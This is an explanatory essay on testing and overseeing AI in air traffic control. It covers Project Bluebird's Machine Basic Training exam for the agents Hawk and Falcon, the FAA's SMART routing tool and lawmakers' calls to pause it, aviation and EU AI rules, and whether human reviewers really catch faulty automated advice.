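Every new controller at NATS takes a five-month course called Area Basic. Trainees study subjects such as aviation law and weather, and control simulated traffic in about 30 exercises set in a fictional sector called Medway. The course follows requirements from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Project Bluebird adapted the course into one for AI agents, called Machine Basic Training.

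Instructors grade human trainees on six competencies, and the machine version covers four of them.

| Competency | What instructors look for | Graded for machines? |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety** | Aircraft stay 5 nautical miles or 1,000 feet apart, and would do so without further instructions | Yes |
| **Controlling** | Turns, climbs and descents are effective and well timed | Yes |
| **Planning** | The trainee anticipates traffic and acts early | Yes |
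| **Coordination** | Aircraft leave the sector at the agreed place and level | Partly |
| **Communication** | The trainee uses correct radio phrases and manages the frequency | No |
| **Human factors** | The trainee has a good attitude and recovers from mistakes | No |

Agents can practise on the training exercises as often as their developers like, but the three 30-minute exam exercises stay hidden. An instructor watches the agent, writes a report and grades each competency as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved. A certified assessor then reads all the reports together and rates each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. An agent must be satisfactory in every competency to pass, but there is no fixed pass mark. A small, isolated error seldom leads to failure, but a repeated one can.

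The exam is fair only if the simulator reproduces the conflicts that instructors built into the exercises. To check this, the researchers replayed trainees' recorded instructions in their own simulator and compared the flight paths with the originals. The average horizontal error was no more than 0.26 nautical miles in any exercise. In the worst exercise, about 8 percent of aircraft exceeded the accepted limits of 2.5 miles or 500 feet. The researchers confirmed by hand that these errors did not add or remove a conflict.

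Carvell and colleagues also checked whether instructors agreed with one another. They mixed recordings of human trainees and AI agents in 19 scenarios of about 30 minutes each, and at least seven instructors graded each scenario independently. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Randomly shuffled grades produced far lower correlations. Instructors were about as consistent when grading AI agents as when grading trainees.

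A correlation of 0.59 still leaves room for disagreement about a single run. A standard formula estimates how much more reliable the average of several instructors' grades would be:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of instructors and r is the correlation between two of them. With three instructors instead of one, the reliability rises from 0.59 to 0.81. Having several instructors grade each exam run would make a borderline result depend less on who graded it.

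### How Hawk and Falcon scored

Project Bluebird entered its two agents, the rule-based Hawk and the route-optimising Falcon, in January 2025. It tested a revised Hawk in August.

| Agent and test date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Falcon, January** | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| **Hawk, January** | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
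| **Hawk, August** | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory |

Neither agent passed. Falcon did well on coordination because its designers required every plan to meet the agreed exit levels. Hawk missed several exit levels in January. Its developers used the instructors' reports to correct this and make it detect conflicts earlier. The exam exercises appear to have been the same both times, so some of Hawk's improvement may not carry over to unfamiliar traffic.

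The safety grades show why the researchers wanted human examiners. According to the assessors' comments, both agents kept aircraft the required distance apart, yet both failed. Trainees must give instructions that remain safe even if no others follow. Suppose one aircraft is climbing from 30,000 to 36,000 feet and will cross the path of another at 34,000. An agent could clear the climbing aircraft to 36,000 feet and plan to turn it later. A well-trained controller would clear it to 33,000 feet first, and higher only once the two had passed. If the radio failed before then, the climbing aircraft would level off 1,000 feet below the other.

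A researcher who counted only losses of separation would have given both agents a perfect safety score. The difference also matters when an agent stops working and a controller has to take over. Fail-safe instructions give the controller time to understand the traffic, but an agent that was relying on issuing another instruction may leave a conflict that the controller has to find immediately.

Three half-hour exercises can reveal poor technique, but not rare failures. If losses of separation happen at random, an agent that causes two an hour still has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 90 minutes without one. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 hours, the agent would have to run for about 30,000 hours without a loss. Human trainees also take a short exam, but they then train further and work under supervision before they control traffic alone.

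### Why a competent agent can be a poor partner

Machine Basic Training leaves out much of what controllers need from a colleague. The agents send instructions through software, so they do not speak to pilots or check that pilots repeat instructions correctly. They can instruct several aircraft at once, although a real radio frequency carries one voice at a time. The simulator sets agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance, and researchers can turn off the wind. Carvell and colleagues say that working out what human factors should mean for a machine will be a critical part of their future work.

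More importantly, no controller worked with either agent during the exam. The grades therefore describe only the agent, while the results of a controller and an agent working together also depend on whether the controller notices the agent's errors and leaves its good decisions alone. In the separate study by Procter and colleagues, controllers who watched Hawk and Falcon could consider an agent safe but still not trust it. An agent could pass every competency and still work poorly with a controller if it changed its plans too often for the controller to follow.

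Researchers could use the course to test teamwork by having controllers do the same exercises with and without an agent, and comparing both sets of results with the agent's results when working alone. They would also need to introduce errors and sudden breakdowns. For example, if Falcon stopped four minutes before an aircraft's planned turn, the examiners could see whether the controller knew the turn was still needed.

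The machine version has no regulatory force, and an agent that passed it would not be licensed to control aircraft. Carvell and colleagues plan to discuss more formal methods of assurance with the regulator.

### How a SMART recommendation becomes a decision

The FAA's tool, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), predicts where there will be more flights than an airport or a block of airspace can handle. It uses about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. In June 2026 the FAA awarded Air Space Intelligence an $875 million, 12-year contract to supply it, according to Shepardson (2026), in *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*.

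Suppose the FAA's SMART tool predicts at noon that thunderstorms will cut a sector's capacity at 5 p.m. from 40 flights an hour to 28, when 34 are due. Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*, explains that FAA specialists at a SMART centre in Washington review the data and send scheduling recommendations to the national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. Here they might propose sending six flights around the storm. The command centre passes the proposal to the facilities responsible for the airspace, and local managers decide whether to act on it. The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes the tool as a planning layer alongside existing systems and states that controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft safely apart.

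The FAA began limited use of SMART on 21 September 2026 for flights at Washington's three main airports. On 10 November it announced an expansion to the airspace of all 22 US en-route centres. By then, it said, 180 flights had taken new routes with SMART's help, saving an average of 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel each. That is between three and four reroutes a day, with a total saving of 30 hours and about 14,000 gallons.

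These figures suggest that the tool can be useful, but they do not measure how well people relied on it. Suppose that local managers accepted 180 recommendations, and compare two ways in which the average saving could be 10 minutes:

| | Helpful reroutes | Harmful reroutes | Total saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All advice was good** | 180, saving 10 minutes each | None | 1,800 minutes |
| **Some advice was bad** | 150, saving 14 minutes each | 30, costing 10 minutes each | 1,800 minutes |

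In the second case, managers over-relied on SMART 30 times. Rejecting those recommendations would have saved another 300 minutes. The average is the same in both cases. It also omits under-reliance, because the 180 flights exclude any that managers wrongly declined to reroute.

To measure reliance, the FAA would have to publish how many recommendations SMART and its specialists made, how many of those managers rejected, and what would probably have happened without them. It would also need to count delays to other flights, since rerouting one aircraft can take up space that another was going to use. Some of the 180 flights might have been rerouted without SMART, because flow managers already did this work.

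### The case for SMART and the case for a pause

Representative Ocasio-Cortez (2026) was among more than two dozen lawmakers who asked the FAA on 9 October to pause the tool. The lawmakers said they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports. Several sources had also told them that front-line staff learned of the launch only days in advance, or not at all. They cited research showing that people tend to over-rely on automated recommendations, especially when overworked, and pointed out that the US was already short of controllers.

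Several of their questions concern matters that the published savings don't cover. They asked how much weight staff should give SMART's recommendations, and whether staff could override one after local managers had accepted it. They also asked whether the FAA recorded each acceptance and override, and how it would judge the success of a 90-day evaluation that they understood would come before any nationwide use. A 90-day period starting at the launch would have ended on 20 December, but the FAA announced the national expansion on day 50. Pope notes that the FAA did not address the questions about testing and training in its announcement.

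Defenders of SMART stress that it only helps people plan. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called it "dumb AI" and said that controllers would always control the airspace, Shepardson reports. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford argued that better tools would lead to better decisions. Their strongest point is that SMART gives people time. Staff can consider changes hours or days ahead, and FAA personnel must review every recommendation (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*). A poor reroute usually wastes fuel and delays the flight by minutes, and controllers can still correct it in flight.

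Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, reports that Representative Don Beyer felt partly reassured after speaking to Bedford. The following week, Beyer nevertheless helped lead the call for a pause.

The supplier's case rests on its experience with airlines. In the FAA's announcement of the contract, the supplier's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, described the technology as commercially proven. Alaska Airlines uses the company's earlier tool, Flyways, which suggests routes and leaves the choice to the airline's dispatchers. In Michigan Public's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026), the airline reports that Flyways saves it tens of thousands of flying hours and roughly a million gallons of fuel a year. These figures are hard to reconcile, because a million gallons over even 10,000 hours is 100 gallons an hour, whereas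 the FAA's figures for SMART imply a saving of 480 gallons an hour. Even if both of Alaska's figures are right, one airline's experience is limited evidence about a system that has to balance the interests of many airlines.

*FAA Seeks Ownership Stake in Air Traffic AI Contractor* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA has also been negotiating a possible ownership stake in Air Space Intelligence. The agency runs US air traffic control and regulates aviation safety. A stake in the supplier would give it a financial interest in the success of a tool whose safety it judges, which strengthens the case for an outside audit.

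Controllers' views are less clear. In April 2026, WYSU (2026) reported that Nick Daniels, president of the controllers' union, thought automating routine work would leave controllers freer to deal with critical situations. He was supporting modernisation in general, five months before SMART launched. Bainbridge's work on automation suggests a drawback, since people also rely on routine work to keep the skills they need in critical situations. The lawmakers asked the FAA whether it had consulted the union about SMART.

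Some FAA employees questioned how fast the agency was moving, and lawmakers raised reports of possible retaliation against those employees in a second letter on 24 November. Ryan (2026), in *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*, reports that 24 House Democrats wrote that they had still received no substantive information showing that the system "was properly validated before its nationwide expansion". They had requested an audit in October and asked for an answer by 30 November. They also mentioned a nationwide halt to departures on 13 November, three days after the expansion. The FAA attributes the halt to a telecommunications failure and says SMART played no part because it does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system.

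A missing test report does not mean SMART is unsafe, and nobody has linked the tool to an accident. But the FAA is asking the public to rely on its review process, and the evidence it has published is about time and fuel, not safety. The lawmakers' request for a log of accepted and rejected recommendations is reasonable whether or not a pause is justified.

### What the rules require

A White House budget office memorandum, M-25-21, sets rules for AI in US federal agencies. As the lawmakers point out, it classes AI in traffic control systems as high-impact. An agency using such AI must test it beforehand, assess its effects with an independent review, and give its operators enough training. The lawmakers asked for the documents showing that the Department of Transportation had done this or, if it had decided that SMART was not high-impact, for the written decision.

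The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI into levels by how it shares work and authority with people. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning covers levels 1 and 2, and it reserves level 3 for more advanced automation. The examples in the table are illustrations, not EASA's own classifications.

| Level | The machine's role | The person's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1A** | Supplies or analyses information | Full | A display projecting flight paths |
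| **1B** | Helps the person choose an action | Full | A tool recommending a reroute |
| **2A: cooperation** | Carries out tasks the person assigns | Full | An agent handling one aircraft at a controller's request |
| **2B: collaboration** | Works towards a shared goal and adjusts the plan with the person | Partial | An agent and a controller managing a sector together |
| **3** | Decides and acts largely by itself | Limited or none | An agent managing a sector alone |

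The levels help regulators ask for more evidence as a machine does more of the work. Level 2B, for instance, requires the person and the machine to share a common picture of the situation, which Machine Basic Training does not test. In November 2025, EASA proposed more detailed technical specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

But a person can have formal authority without much freedom in practice. A level 1B tool leaves the choice entirely to the controller, but a controller with ten seconds to decide may have no realistic option except to accept the tool's advice. TCAS, though not a machine-learning system, shows the same gap, because pilots still fly the aircraft but must obey its resolution advisories.

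The EU's AI Act of 2024 instead lists high-risk uses, including AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity. Developers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. The grid company must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

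The Act puts less emphasis on under-reliance, although an operator who ignores a correct warning of an overload can do just as much harm. It is also unclear which grid tools the Act covers. An assistant that prevents lines from overloading might count as a safety component, while a load forecast used to buy electricity probably would not. A developer can argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. That argument would be weak for a tool whose advice operators nearly always follow, even if the manual leaves the decision to them.

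Under the original text, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as electricity supply.

The EU AI Act leaves most safety-related aviation AI to aviation law, but requires the EU to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new aviation rules. The duty of human oversight therefore applies to air traffic control indirectly, through rules that EASA helps to draft.

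In the US power industry, NERC's mandatory standards apply whether or not a control room uses AI. Companies must staff their real-time desks with certified operators, and transmission operators must make sure that someone or something assesses the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes. They must also have a monitor that alerts staff when the alarm software fails. FirstEnergy's operators were already responsible for the grid in 2003, but they had no such warning and did not know that their screens were out of date.

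### Does naming a decision-maker provide a real check?

All of these rules assume that a person can catch the machine's mistakes, which depends partly on how much time the person has. Suppose a local manager receives 12 recommendations in an hour and needs six minutes to check each one properly, or 72 minutes in total. If other duties take up half of the hour, the manager can check five and has to accept or reject the other seven without checking them properly. A manager who accepts those seven and catches 60 percent of the faults in the five will catch only 25 percent of all faults, though the official record would still show 12 human decisions.

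Adding reviewers helps less than it seems to if each assumes that somebody else has done the checking. SMART's recommendations pass through specialists, the command centre and local managers. If each of the three independently caught half of the faulty ones, only one in eight would get through. But if the second and third trusted the first and caught only a tenth of what reached them, the share getting through would be

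0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405

or about 40 percent. The reviewers may also share the same wrong information. When PJM's forecasters and dispatchers underestimated demand before Winter Storm Elliott, two groups of people had agreed on the figure. A local manager adds most to the chain by knowing something that the others do not, such as that two controllers have just gone home sick.

The person who bears the responsibility may not have made the decision. Suppose a sector can handle 40 flights an hour, and SMART predicts 34. Managers accept a plan that adds five, for a total of 39. The prediction turns out to be four too low, so 43 aircraft arrive. The controller is responsible for keeping them apart, but had no part in the managers' decision hours earlier. Supervisors can still split the sector or hold aircraft outside it if they have the staff and notice the problem in time. The lawmakers' question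 about overriding a plan after managers have accepted it therefore matters, and "controllers remain responsible" is an incomplete answer.

Formal responsibility can achieve little when a person has only seconds to act. Before the collision near Reagan National, the controller had the authority to turn either aircraft, but he was overloaded and had only 26 seconds and an uninformative alert to go on. A rule restating that he was in charge would not have given him more time or a clearer alert.

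There are still good reasons to name a decision-maker. Someone must have clear authority to stop a faulty system, and people who know they will answer for a decision may take more care over it. Investigators also need to know who could have acted. For tomorrow's load forecast or a reroute planned several hours ahead, a named person with independent information and enough time can properly check the machine's advice.

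When time is too short for that, a regulator can settle the decision in advance, as aviation authorities did by requiring pilots to follow TCAS. People still decide, but while designing and testing the system, when they have months to weigh its errors. Those who set the rule and approved the machine should then bear most of the responsibility for a bad outcome, since the pilot has little discretion left.

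The FAA could test whether local managers provide a real check on SMART by replaying past days to them in a simulator. At their normal workload, the managers would review 80 sound recommendations and 20 that researchers had made faulty. If they rejected 18 of the faulty ones and accepted 76 of the sound ones, they would be providing a real check. If they rejected only three of the faulty ones, the FAA would need to give them more time or better information, or stop counting their approval as a safeguard.
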